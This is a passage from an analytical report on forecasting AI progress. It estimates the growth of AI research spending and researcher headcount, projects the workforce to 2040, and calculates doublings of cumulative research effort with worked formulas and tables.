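These statistics allow a rough conversion of spending into researchers. American businesses spent $722 billion on R&D in 2023 and employed the equivalent of 1.3 million full-time researchers. That is about $555,000 per researcher, including support staff, materials and depreciation. At that cost, $65 billion pays for about 117,000 researchers. Assuming the cost per researcher rose by 5% a year from 2020, the effective number of AI researchers grew by 40% a year, nearly four times the 11% in the middle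 case for headcount.

| Measure | Source | Earlier | Later | Growth per year | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research by US businesses | NCSES; National Science Board | $20.6bn (2020) | $65bn (2023) | 47% | Companies may relabel other research |
| OpenAI's research expense | TechSpot | $7.8bn (2024) | $19.2bn (2025) | 146% | One company in one year |
| OpenAI's research computing | Epoch AI | $5bn (2024) | $9bn (2025, projected) | 80% | An estimate followed by a projection |
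| Anthropic's computing for all uses | Sacra | $4.4bn (January–September 2025) | $18.8bn (January–September 2026) | 329% | Includes customers and higher prices |

None of the growth rates in the table is adjusted for pay or prices, and none covers the whole world. The two companies are among the fastest-growing in the field, so only the 47% rate could represent AI research more widely.

### How much of the money pays people

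Research computing costs more than staff at the companies with usable figures. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI calculates from these accounts that MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on all its staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Research computing therefore cost between 2.5 and 3 times as much as staff, including staff who did no research.

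Pay is harder to separate from other research spending at the larger American companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving customers. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to computing and less than $3 billion to pay and other costs. In 2025, payments to Microsoft made up 55% of OpenAI's research expense. The remaining $8.6 billion may include computing from other suppliers, so it cannot all be counted as pay.

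A laboratory's budget can grow much faster than its staff. For example, suppose a laboratory spends $25 million on pay and $75 million on computing. If the next year it employs 13% more people, pays each of them 15% more and doubles its spending on computing, its budget rises by 82%. Dividing the new budget by 1.15 to adjust for higher pay reduces the increase to 59%, which is still more than four times the growth in staff. The adjustment corrects for higher pay but treats all the extra spending on computing as if it were spending on more staff.

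OpenAI's accounts show the same gap on a larger scale. If its research staff had doubled in 2025, growing far faster than the whole field by any measure, its research expense per person would still have risen by 23%. If its staff had grown by 40%, the rate used earlier to illustrate a fast-growing group of laboratories, expense per person would have risen by 75%. Anthropic would have needed more than four times as many researchers in 2026 as in 2025 for its staff to grow as fast as its computing bill.

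### Computing as a multiplier

Counting computing as staff could be a mistake, depending on what computing does for research. One view is that it multiplies each researcher's work. Someone who can run ten experiments a week learns more than someone who can run one, but a headcount doesn't measure that difference.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have made this view more plausible. Tunguz, a technology investor, points out that in August 2026 agents worked 3.14 hours for every hour OpenAI's researchers worked, and the typical researcher ran four agents at once. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that it may soon reach what its safety policy defines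 as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

In Jones's model of research, this would mean replacing the number of researchers, *L*, with *L* × *m*, where *m* is how much research each person does now compared with before. If *m* doubles, a laboratory with the same staff does twice as much research each year.

But *m* has to describe research done, and money is a very bad measure of that. According to Tunguz, the median OpenAI researcher used $14 worth of AI a day in late March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports more than $600 a day by mid-August, and OpenAI's figure for November is $2,400. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, slightly more than the $555,000 that American businesses spent per researcher in 2023. A forecaster who converted dollars into people at $555,000 per person would count each median researcher as 1.006 people in March and 2.08 in November,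 so the estimate of research effort would double within months even if no one were hired.

Over roughly the same months, the AI bill rose about 170-fold while the agents' success rate doubled. The success rate does not measure total research, since completed tasks may also have become harder or more numerous. Still, research probably grew far less than the bill. The $2,400 median is based on list prices, which customers pay and which probably exceed OpenAI's computing costs. But the median leaves out how much the heaviest users spend, and in August one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day.

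### Computing as a separate input

The other view treats computing and people as different ingredients. Researchers choose the experiments and interpret the results, and computers run the experiments. Adding more of one while the other stays fixed helps only up to a point. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, calls AI research "a complex process with many potential bottlenecks" and gives this as a reason not to expect overall progress to speed up as much as the use of agents.

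Economists often describe two such ingredients with the formula

research effort = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α)

where *C* is the amount of computing and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of people. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 11% a year and computing by 80%. If people have three quarters of the weight, effort grows by 25% a year. If they have one quarter, it grows by 60%. If an extra experiment is useless without an extra person to design it, the formula no longer applies and effort grows at only 11%, however many computers the laboratory rents.

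Nobody has measured α for AI research well enough to choose among these. A common shortcut sets the weights equal to shares of cost. If three quarters of the budget goes to computing, roughly as at MiniMax, this gives 60%. The shortcut assumes that laboratories can easily replace people with computing and have already found the cheapest mix. That is doubtful in a market where some laboratories rent chips at short notice and others pay tens of millions for a single researcher.

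Bloom and his co-authors divide research spending, including equipment, by researchers' pay. When pay and equipment keep roughly constant shares of the budget, the result grows at about the same rate as the number of researchers, regardless of how much the equipment helps them. In AI, computing has taken a growing share of the budget, so spending divided by pay has grown faster than the number of researchers. The same method therefore measures something different for AI than for the whole economy, and the inclusion of equipment in their data doesn't settle how to measure the growth of AI research spending.

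### When to use spending and when to use headcount

Headcount is the better choice for the main forecast. It matches the definition of a researcher-year, which excludes work done by AI systems, and a forecaster can estimate it back to 1956. Its likely error is to make AGI look too far away. If computing and agents have multiplied what a researcher can do, each year since about 2023 has produced more research than headcount indicates, and the next few years will produce even more.

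Dividing total spending on AI researchers' pay, excluding other costs, by the pay of comparable researchers gives a measure of research effort that is useful where people are hard to count, as in companies that publish little. It could also give leading laboratories more weight than a count of authors does. However, if companies bid up the pay of a few hundred people, the measure could rise sharply without a matching rise in effort. Published figures don't yet allow this calculation for the whole field, because the official surveys combine spending on AI researchers' pay with spending on their computing.

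Total research spending suits a forecaster who believes that a dollar of computing advances AI about as much as a dollar of pay. At a steady 11% a year, cumulative effort doubles about every six and a half years, compared with about every two years at the 40% implied by the American survey. If that belief is wrong, the forecast has far too many doublings and too high a probability of AGI, and it would extend a recent burst of spending into years when budgets may not be able to keep up.

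Forecasters who measure research effort by spending have to measure past effort in the same unit. Suppose a field has accumulated one million researcher-years and now employs 100,000 people, but its budget would pay for 200,000 effective researchers. If forecasters add 200,000 a year to a past total counted in people, cumulative effort appears to double in five years instead of ten, only because the unit changed. A consistent count would make the past total larger. It would also assign more failed trials to the recent years of high spending, which would lower the estimated chance of success in each later trial.

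## Projecting researchers and spending to 2040

AI research cannot outgrow other research forever, because it would eventually employ every researcher in the world. In Davidson's example, 22,000 AI researchers growing in number by 12.9% a year would become about 360 million by 2100, roughly 5% of the world's present population. Davidson expects the number to level off by then. Anyone forecasting to 2040 has to ask whether this limit matters within 14 years, and whether something else could slow the field sooner.

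### How much room is left

The projection depends on how many AI researchers there are now. The share of researchers and engineers in Interface's job profiles implied about 230,000 outside China. For China, Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) cites a count of 30,000 from Digital Science, which runs a large research database. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that, on this count, China has more researchers than the US, Britain and Europe combined. Digital Science must therefore use a much narrower definition than Stanford HAI, which lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States alone. If China also matches the US, Britain and Europe combined on a broader definition, the world has roughly 400,000 AI researchers, though a strict count could give 100,000 and a generous one a million.

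The world had 1,486 researchers of all kinds per million people in 2023, or about 12 million working full time, according to *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026). Their number grew by 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023. At that rate, it will reach 13.7 million in 2026 and 25 million in 2040. AI researchers are now about 3% of the total.

If the number of AI researchers grew at Davidson's rate of 12.9% a year, it would rise from 400,000 to 2.2 million by 2040, or 9% of all researchers. At 11% a year it would reach 1.7 million, or 7%, and at 20% it would reach 5.1 million, or 21%. The field would need every researcher in the world by about 2052 if it grew at 20% a year, but not until the 2080s at 11%.

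Recruitment would become difficult well before then. In 2040, an AI workforce growing by 20% a year would add about 860,000 people, while research as a whole would add 1.05 million. Four out of five additional researchers would have to work on AI, compared with one in six if the AI workforce grew by 11% a year.

These shares depend heavily on the starting headcount. Growth of 20% a year would take AI researchers to 5% of all researchers in 2040 if there are 100,000 today, and to half if there are a million. The shares are also a little too high, because the UN counts researchers in full-time equivalents, while counts of AI researchers are headcounts. The world total could also grow faster than 4.4% a year if AI attracts people who would otherwise not have done research. So the size of the research workforce is no obstacle to 11% growth before 2040, but it makes 20% growth hard to sustain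 if AI researchers are counted broadly.

### Students and recruits from other fields

Computing programmes in the United States lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students in two years, according to figures published in October 2026 by the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges (Business Standard, October 2026, *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*). The Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* puts the fall among graduate students at 14% in autumn 2025, so the next year's fall must have been about 15%.

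Michigan Public (2026) names three causes: limits on student visas, the cancellation of billions of dollars in federal research money, and AI's influence on what students choose to study. They affect research differently. A student who cannot get an American visa may study AI in Germany or India instead. A cancelled grant may remove a doctoral place. A student who avoids computing because AI now writes code may never have wanted to do research.

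The drop in graduate students may also exaggerate the loss of future researchers. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that the number of international graduate students in all subjects fell by 4.3% in a year, to about 148,000. According to Michigan Public, the decline in autumn 2025 was mostly in master's programmes and came after the number had risen by about half over several years. Many people with a master's degree become engineers, while research posts more often require a doctorate. Enrolment in engineering has also risen, and engineers can move into AI later.

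The fall in master's students will reduce the number of recruits within a year or two. The fall in undergraduates will reduce the supply of new PhDs mainly in the second half of the period, because someone who would have started a bachelor's degree in 2026 would have finished it in 2030 and a doctorate in about 2035.

When recruitment falls, growth falls by a larger percentage, because many recruits only replace people who leave. In its projection for 2023 to 2033, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 3,400 openings a year for computer and information research scientists. Its later projections put growth in the occupation at only about 800 jobs a year. AI research probably has high turnover too. If everyone who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2021 but not in 2025 had left research, about 16% would have left each year, though some must have moved to companies that keep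 their work secret.

Suppose that for every 100 AI researchers, 15 leave each year and 26 join, which gives growth of 11%. American graduate enrolment has fallen by 27%, but American graduate programmes supply only some of the world's recruits. If they supply a fifth, and their contribution also falls by 27%, growth would drop to 9.6%. If the number joining fell by 27% worldwide, 19 would join and growth would drop to 4%.

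Other fields supplied more than 26,000 new computer science authors on arXiv in 2024, so they could easily fill a gap of that size for a while. If 1% of the world's other researchers switched to AI, the field would gain about 130,000 people, a third of its present size. Software developers are another source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) expects their number in the United States to grow by 267,700, or 15.8%, between 2024 and 2034, which implies that there are already about 1.7 million. Most would need further training to do AI research, but many already do the engineering that experiments require.

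Student numbers are therefore a weak guide to the next few years. They matter more in the 2030s, when the field will be larger and will already have recruited many of the people who could easily switch into it.

### Migration and growth in Asia

Migration to the United States has fallen even faster than enrolment. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. The country still has a small net gain, but it fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These figures are twelve-month averages, so they are presumably people per month. If so, even the peak added fewer than 4,000 people a year to a workforce of about 220,000. The number of AI researchers in the United States could keep growing without this migration.

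Interface finds that, for the first time in years, more AI workers are moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. European countries are also training more of their own. In Finland, the share of AI workers who took their first degree there rose from 50.2% to 59.1% in a year, and in Germany from 46% to 49.8%.

The effect on the world total depends on whether people who cannot get an American visa find research jobs at home. Some countries spend little on research. Countries in Central and Southern Asia, the region that includes India, spent 0.55% of their income on research and development in 2023, a little less than in 2015. The UN puts the world average at 1.92%.

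China is adding researchers quickly and keeping more of them. According to City AM, half of the researchers who presented work at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. Over the past year, the share of Chinese-trained people in the AI workforces of several other countries has fallen. Job-profile data that leave out China therefore miss some of the global growth in researchers. This growth also helps researchers elsewhere. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that China is the strongest research partner of the US, the UK and the EU.

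India has more room to grow because it starts from a lower level. Central and Southern Asia, which includes India, had 353 researchers per million people in 2023, up from 234 in 2015, compared with 4,358 in Europe and Northern America. About two billion people live in the region, so reaching the current world average would add more than two million researchers across all subjects. Indian-trained people already make up over 16% of the world's AI workforce, and their share of the US AI workforce rose from 15.6% to 19.0% in one year.

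India's current programmes train far more engineers than researchers. Hyderabad's skills academy aims to train 250,000 AI engineers, while Interface's figures for the national IndiaAI Mission include 500 PhD candidates. Those 500 would add about 0.1% to the world's AI researchers.

From 2015 to 2023, the total number of researchers in the two leading regions rose by 5.7% a year in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 2.9% a year in Europe and Northern America. An AI field that grows by 11% a year has to take people from other subjects in both regions, and it can do so for a long time because it is still small.

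### How many researchers companies will want

Even if enough people are qualified, employers may not pay for them all. At the $555,000 that American businesses spent per researcher in 2023, 400,000 AI researchers cost about $220 billion a year. In 2040, the 1.7 million researchers implied by 11% growth would cost about $960 billion, and the 5.1 million implied by 20% growth would cost $2.9 trillion, four times what American businesses spent on all R&D in 2023. These estimates may be too low because they assume no increase in pay, or too high because they apply American costs worldwide. Interface quotes a median salary for software professionals of $12,000 in the Indian state of Karnataka, against $131,450 in the United States. Companies could afford many more researchers by hiring more in India, although the best AI researchers there would cost far more than the median.

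Job advertisements show strong demand up to the start of 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used software to find about 1.6 million American advertisements since 2010 for people who design, train, improve or deploy AI systems. Of these, 331,445 appeared in 2025. CSET also estimated that 519,000 people in the United States did such work in March 2026. The number of advertisements does not directly measure workforce growth, since many are for replacements and some may never lead to a hire. The jobs also include deploying finished systems, which is not research.

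The main uncertainty is whether AI that does research work will lead companies to hire fewer people or more. If agents double the research each person can do, a company that wants the same amount of research needs half as many people. But each result is also cheaper, so the company may want more of them, and if it wants three times as many, it needs 50% more people. The number of researchers grows if demand for research rises faster than output per person.

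Laboratories will probably hire more researchers at first. They compete to build the best model, and a laboratory that cut its staff would fall behind a rival that kept both its people and its agents. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so people have to finish or check a lot of work. As long as some essential part of research needs a person, faster progress on the rest makes that person more valuable.

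But agents also use money that could pay for people. At list prices, the AI that the median OpenAI researcher uses already costs about as much as a researcher, so a laboratory with a fixed budget could pay for it by hiring one fewer person. It might cut junior hiring first, because junior staff usually do shorter tasks that are easier to check. The number of experienced researchers would then fall some years later, because fewer people would have gained experience.

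It is too early to tell from the hiring data, because CSET's data on job advertisements end in February 2026 and most of the increase in agent use at OpenAI came after March. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that new technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers need time to reorganise work. AI laboratories may need less time than most employers, since they build the technology and use it first.

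Hiring of AI researchers could fall without AGI having arrived. A system could replace most of them but be unable to do many other jobs, or could cost more than the people it replaced. The number of human researchers might then fall while research sped up, and a forecast that counts only people would wrongly project slower progress. Counting the work of AI systems as research effort is a separate change to the method.

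### Published projections of the workforce

Davidson projects that the number of AI researchers will grow by 11% a year until 2036 and by about 4% a year after that. The first rate continues the recent trend, and the second is the long-run growth rate of American R&D. Davidson calls the forecasts beyond 2036 crude, and no specific event is expected that year. On this path, 400,000 researchers at the end of 2026 would grow to about 1.14 million in 2036 and 1.34 million in 2040. If growth stayed at 11%, there would be 28% more researchers in 2040, so for this purpose it matters little whether growth slows in 2036.

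The American government's projection is much lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that the number of computer and information research scientists will rise by 21.8% between 2025 and 2035, or 2% a year. This is still one of the ten fastest-growing occupations, as total American employment is projected to rise by only 3.5% over the decade. If the number of AI researchers worldwide grew by 2% a year, it would reach only about 530,000 in 2040.

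However, the occupation is a poor match for AI research. FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* gives the increase as 8,400 jobs, so the occupation has only about 38,500 people today. CSET counts more than 13 times as many people who develop AI. Most of them must have other job titles, such as software developer or data scientist, and some of the 38,500 study other parts of computing. In the same projection, the number of data scientists grows by 34.6%, or 3% a year.

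The bureau's method also excludes the developments that matter most here, because it extends past relationships between industries and jobs and assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The bureau warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. Its projection of ten-year growth for research scientists has hardly followed the AI boom, going from 26% in the edition that started from 2023 to 19.7% in the next and 21.8% in the latest. The 2% rate is useful as a projection for the United States if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

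*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that research effort worldwide, across all subjects, is growing by less than 5% a year, which fits the UN's figure of 4.4%. The paper contrasts this with the total mental work done by AI systems, which it estimates is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Its argument therefore does not depend on how many AI researchers companies hire. For a forecast that counts only people, the rate of less than 5% shows how fast AI research would grow if it kept its present share of the world's researchers.

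### How far spending can grow

Spending on AI research will reach its limits sooner than the number of researchers will, because it has been growing much faster. If American businesses' spending on AI research kept growing by 40% a year after adjustment for pay, in 2031 it would pass the $722 billion that American businesses spent on all R&D in 2023. By 2040 it would reach nearly $20 trillion at 2023 pay, 27 times that total. No company or government could justify spending that much on research done by people, so growth has to slow well before then unless AI makes the whole economy much larger.

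Few published projections of AI research spending extend to 2040, and an early one shows how difficult they are. In 2021 Davidson assumed that computing for the most expensive single training run would cost $1 billion by 2036 and then stay at that level, with a cautious estimate of $100 million and a bold one of $100 billion. In 2024, OpenAI alone spent roughly half a billion dollars on the final training runs of the models it released. That total covers several runs, but it suggests that spending had almost reached Davidson's central estimate 12 years early. Davidson had noted that $100 billion was plausible only if earlier investments showed promising results, which they did.

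Research spending could rise so quickly because of investors' money, and its dependence on that money is also why the growth might stop. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Its long-term purchase commitments make a sudden fall in its spending less likely in the next few years, but it can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending. If neither happens, research budgets would have to shrink along with the rest of its spending.

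Across all research, spending and the number of researchers grow at similar rates. From 2015 to 2023, world R&D spending rose by 4.9% a year after inflation, and the number of researchers rose by 4.4% a year. AI spending should eventually grow at a rate similar to the number of AI researchers, because a laboratory cannot keep raising its spending per researcher by a quarter every year.

A reasonable path for spending therefore begins near the recent rate and slows quickly: 40% growth in 2027, 30% in 2028, 20% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 4.3% a year after that. These rates are a judgement and apply to spending divided by researchers' pay. On this path, spending grows 3.7-fold by 2040. Official figures stop at 2023, but if American spending on AI research kept growing by 40% a year until 2026, it would reach about $650 billion in 2040 at 2023 pay levels. That is 90% of what all American business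 R&D received in 2023. If total business R&D grew by 4.3% a year from 2023, AI's share of it would rise from 9% that year to 44% in 2040.

### The paths year by year

The table shows the number of AI researchers at the end of each year as a percentage of the number at the end of 2026. The 2026 number is about 400,000, but the percentages would be the same for any starting number. In the fourth path, the number grows by 11% a year until the end of 2030 and then stays level. The last column shows pay-adjusted spending for the fourth path.

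| End of year | Slow (4.3%) | Middle (11%) | Fast (20%) | Growth stops in 2030 | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 104 | 111 | 120 | 111 | 140 |
| 2028 | 109 | 123 | 144 | 123 | 182 |
| 2029 | 113 | 137 | 173 | 137 | 218 |
| 2030 | 118 | 152 | 207 | 152 | 240 |
| 2031 | 123 | 169 | 249 | 152 | 251 |
| 2032 | 129 | 187 | 299 | 152 | 261 |
| 2033 | 134 | 208 | 358 | 152 | 273 |
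| 2034 | 140 | 230 | 430 | 152 | 284 |
| 2035 | 146 | 256 | 516 | 152 | 297 |
| 2036 | 152 | 284 | 619 | 152 | 309 |
| 2037 | 159 | 315 | 743 | 152 | 323 |
| 2038 | 166 | 350 | 892 | 152 | 336 |
| 2039 | 173 | 388 | 1,070 | 152 | 351 |
| 2040 | 180 | 431 | 1,284 | 152 | 366 |

Except for the fast path, the paths for researchers stay fairly close together until about 2030. By 2040 the fast path has seven times as many researchers as the slow one. The spending path is above even the fast path for researchers until the early 2030s, but it ends below the middle one.

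The slow case, which ends with about 720,000 researchers, requires growth to fall by more than half almost immediately. If 15% of researchers leave each year, the field would have to recruit 19 people a year for every 100 it has, instead of 26, a fall of about a quarter. American graduate enrolment has fallen by that much, but the slow case requires a similar fall in other countries and few people switching to AI from other subjects. Recruitment could also fall this far if companies gave agents the work they would have given to new staff. The slow case keeps AI at about 3% of the world's researchers, which would be surprising after a decade in which it grew much faster than other fields.

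In the middle case there are 1.7 million AI researchers in 2040, and the field takes about 12% of all the researchers the world adds after 2026. China and India would have to supply more of them as American student numbers fall, and employers would have to keep raising their staff budgets by at least 11% a year. None of this is unprecedented, but the present growth rate would have to last another 14 years as the field quadruples in size, so Davidson's slowdown in 2036 is a sensible alternative. The middle case is the best single guide up to about 2035 and is probably too high after that.

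The fast case requires 35 recruits a year for every 100 researchers, and 42% of all the researchers the world adds between 2026 and 2040. Universities could not train that many in time, so most would have to come from other sciences and from software. Even if pay did not rise, spending on staff would have to grow almost 13-fold. Growth this fast could last a few years if investors remain enthusiastic and AI agents make each researcher more valuable. It is hard to believe after the early 2030s for a broad count of researchers, but would be much easier for a narrow group, such as those at the leading laboratories, which could recruit from the rest of the field.

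If growth stops in 2030, the number of researchers stays at about 610,000. This could happen because of a financial crash, government limits on training new models, or AI becoming good enough at research that companies replace only the people who leave. In a crash, spending would probably fall too, and the spending column would be far too high. With capable AI agents, spending could keep rising for years after the workforce stopped growing, and far more research would take place than in a crash, even with the same number of researchers.

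Spending is even less certain than the number of researchers. If growth in pay-adjusted spending fell immediately to 4.3% a year, spending would follow the slow column and reach 180 in 2040. If spending grew by 40% a year until the end of 2030 and by 4.3% a year after that, it would reach 585 in 2040, and American AI research would cost about $1 trillion a year at 2023 pay.

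## Counting the doublings by 2030, 2035 and 2040

An effort-based forecast uses the number of times cumulative effort will double by 2040, and the size of the workforce that year does not enter directly. Cumulative effort includes all the work done before 2026 as well as the work done between 2026 and 2040. In the fast case, the field has almost 13 times as many researchers in 2040 as in 2026, but the cumulative total of researcher-years is less than eight times as large.

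### When growth is steady

If the number of researchers has grown at the same rate for a long time, cumulative effort grows at that rate too. With growth of *g* a year, the number of doublings a year is

log₂(1 + *g*)

where log₂ of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number. Growth of 11% gives 0.15 doublings a year, or one doubling every 6.6 years. Growth of 4.3% gives one every 16.5 years, and growth of 20% gives one every 3.8 years.

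Partial doublings also count. Half a doubling is a 41% increase in cumulative effort, because two such increases in a row double the total, and it contains about 35 of the 1% trials. Davidson's calculations use a continuous version of the 1% rule, in which the number of trials between two dates is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the later total to the earlier one.

Steady growth also means that most AI research is recent. At 11% a year, half of all the research done by the end of 2026 dates from after the spring of 2020, and nine tenths from after 2004. A forecaster therefore needs good figures for the last decade or two, but large errors about the 1960s would have little effect on the number of doublings still to come.

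### When growth changes

The same formula does not work immediately after growth changes. If the number of researchers starts growing by 20% a year at the end of 2026, total research effort to date will double 0.69 times by the end of 2030, not the 1.05 times given by log₂(1.2) × 4. The formula gives the doublings in headcount, a common measure of research effort that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also uses. Headcount measures only current work, while the total also includes decades of work by a smaller field, which faster hiring cannot change.

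Davidson explains this with a field whose workforce grows by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% a year afterwards. The cumulative total of researcher-years still grows at about 11% at first, then slowly approaches 16% growth. By the end of 2036 the total has doubled 2.97 times, compared with 3.43 times in a field that had always grown by 16%. The field that grew more slowly before 2020 has more past work per current researcher, so each new researcher-year adds a smaller percentage to its total.

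The correct count needs one more number, *s*, which is the amount of work the field does in a year at its current size, divided by all the work done so far. With 400,000 researchers and a total of 3.83 million researcher-years, *s* is 0.104. Let *k* be the natural logarithm of 1 + *g*, where *g* is the new growth rate. After *t* years, the total has grown by the factor

*R*(*t*)/*R*(0) = 1 + *s*(e^(*kt*) − 1)/*k*

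where *R* is cumulative effort. The number of doublings is log₂ of the result.

The formula adds up the work of a growing workforce. The term e^(*kt*) equals (1 + *g*)^*t*, the size of the workforce after *t* years relative to its starting size. Subtracting 1 and dividing by *k* gives the work done in those *t* years, measured in years of work at the starting pace. Multiplying by *s* turns this into a share of the total done before the start, and the 1 at the front is that earlier total.

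For the fast case to the end of 2030, *g* is 0.20, *t* is 4 and *k* is 0.1823:

- The workforce grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.0736.
- Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.1823 gives 5.89. In four years, the growing field does as much work as the 2026 workforce would do in almost six.
- Multiplying by 0.1044 gives 0.615, so the total rises by 61.5%.
- The logarithm of 1.615 to base 2 is 0.69.

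The value of *s* comes from assuming that the field grew by 11% a year until the end of 2026. Under steady growth, *s* equals the *k* for that growth rate, which here is the natural logarithm of 1.11, or 0.104. If growth then stays at 11%, *s* and *k* cancel and the formula gives the same result as log₂(1 + *g*). If the workforce stops growing, *k* is zero and the formula would divide by zero, but the total then simply grows by the factor 1 + *st*.

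### The doublings in each case

The table counts doublings from the end of 2026. In every row the field has grown by 11% a year up to that date.

| Growth in researchers after 2026 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | Total effort in 2040 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 2.5 |
| Slow (4.3%) | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| 11% to 2030, then none | 0.60 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 3.1 |
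| 11% to 2036, then 4.3% | 0.60 | 1.36 | 2.05 | 4.1 |
| Middle (11%) | 0.60 | 1.36 | 2.11 | 4.3 |
| Fast (20%) | 0.69 | 1.76 | 2.96 | 7.8 |

The choice of growth rate has little effect on total research effort by 2030. The fast case has 75% more researchers than the slow one by then, but only 11% more total effort. If the field starts with 400,000 people, it adds 1.7 million researcher-years in the slow case and 2.4 million in the fast case to the 3.8 million already accumulated. A workforce that stayed at 400,000 would contribute most of the added researcher-years in either case.

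For the same reason, a sudden halt in hiring would lower the count for 2030 only a little. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists recruiting among the limits that could soon slow the growth of inputs to AI research. But if the number of researchers stopped growing at the end of 2026, cumulative effort would still grow by half a doubling by 2030, compared with 0.60 of a doubling in the middle case.

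The cases spread apart in the 2030s because the research done after 2026 begins to exceed all the research done before it. In the fast case, it makes up 87% of the total by 2040. The field adds 26 million researcher-years in the fast case, 13 million in the middle case and under 8 million in the slow case. The gap between the fast and slow cases grows from 0.15 doublings in 2030 to 1.38 in 2040.

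Even after 14 years, cumulative effort is not growing at the same rate as the workforce. In the fast case, cumulative effort is growing by about 14% a year at the end of 2030, 17% at the end of 2035 and 19% at the end of 2040. In the slow case, it is still growing by 6.5% a year in 2040, although the number of researchers has grown by only 4.3% a year since 2026. Someone who used 4.3% for cumulative effort as well would count 0.85 doublings by 2040 instead of 1.58, which would make AGI look too unlikely. When workforce growth speeds up, the same mistake makes AGI look too likely.

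If growth stops in 2030, the total first grows at 11% for four years, which multiplies it by 1.518. Because growth was steady until then, *s* is still 0.104, and ten more years of work by a constant workforce multiply the total by 1 + 0.104 × 10, or 2.04. The result is 3.1 times the 2026 total, or 1.63 doublings. The slow case ends with more researchers but produces slightly fewer doublings, because it has fewer researchers for most of the period.

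After 2030, though, the first doubling on that path takes 9.6 years, the second 19 and the third 38, because the same number of people must match an ever larger total of past work. Davidson points out that with a constant workforce, a new trial eventually occurs only when the field's age has grown by another 1%.

The slowdown that Davidson expects after 2036 removes only 0.06 doublings by 2040, so a forecaster who is unsure about the late 2030s can use the path with or without it.

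### Why short ups and downs matter little

Engineers and economists have long counted doublings to forecast costs. An experience curve assumes that the cost of making a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested such forecasts on 51 products and technologies, from beer to solar panels, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

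They found that cumulative production grows much more smoothly than yearly production. In their 39 years of data on primary aluminium, for example, output grew by about 9% a year, not far from the middle case for AI researchers. The standard deviation of yearly growth (how far it typically strays from its average) was about 26 percentage points for output, but only 4 for cumulative output.

Lafond and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for this smoothing. If growth varies at random from year to year around an average *k*, the standard deviation of growth in the total is that of growth in yearly output multiplied by the square root of tanh(*k*/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For a field growing by 11% a year, the multiplier is 0.23. If growth in the number of researchers typically differs from its average by 10 percentage points, growth in cumulative effort differs from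 its average by only about 2.3. The rule applies when the yearly variations are independent of one another. A lasting change in growth eventually affects the total, as the figures for 2040 show.

Smooth growth limits how much a forecaster can gain from counting effort. When Lafond and colleagues gave their experience curves the true figures for future production, their cost forecasts were only slightly better than those based on the date alone. Over a few years, cumulative AI research will probably also grow steadily enough to track the date closely. The forecast then depends mainly on the average growth rate, which recent history largely determines.

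### What a hiring surge does to the count

All the figures in the table depend on *s* being 0.104. If the field has recently grown faster than 11%, its current workforce is larger relative to its past work, so *s* is higher and the same future growth produces more doublings.

Suppose the number of researchers grew by 11% a year until the end of 2021 and then by 20% a year until the end of 2026, roughly as the unadjusted count of arXiv authors suggests. Then *s* is 0.140. Even if growth falls to 4.3% right away, cumulative effort completes 0.69 doublings by 2030, as many as in the fast case without the earlier surge. Growth of 11% gives 0.76 doublings, and growth of 20% gives 0.87. By 2040 the three figures are 1.88, 2.45 and 3.34. For a forecast to 2030, measuring how fast the field grew in the last five years is therefore at least as useful as predicting how fast it will grow in the next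 four.

A surge also increases the number of past doublings. In this example, the field went through 0.89 doublings from the end of 2021 to the end of 2026, instead of 0.75, without producing AGI. A forecaster who raises *s* must also count this extra growth as having failed to produce AGI.

The effect fades if the surge ends. If the number of researchers had grown by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, as conference attendance did, and by 11% a year before and after, *s* would have reached 0.157 in 2018 but fallen back to 0.122 by the end of 2026.

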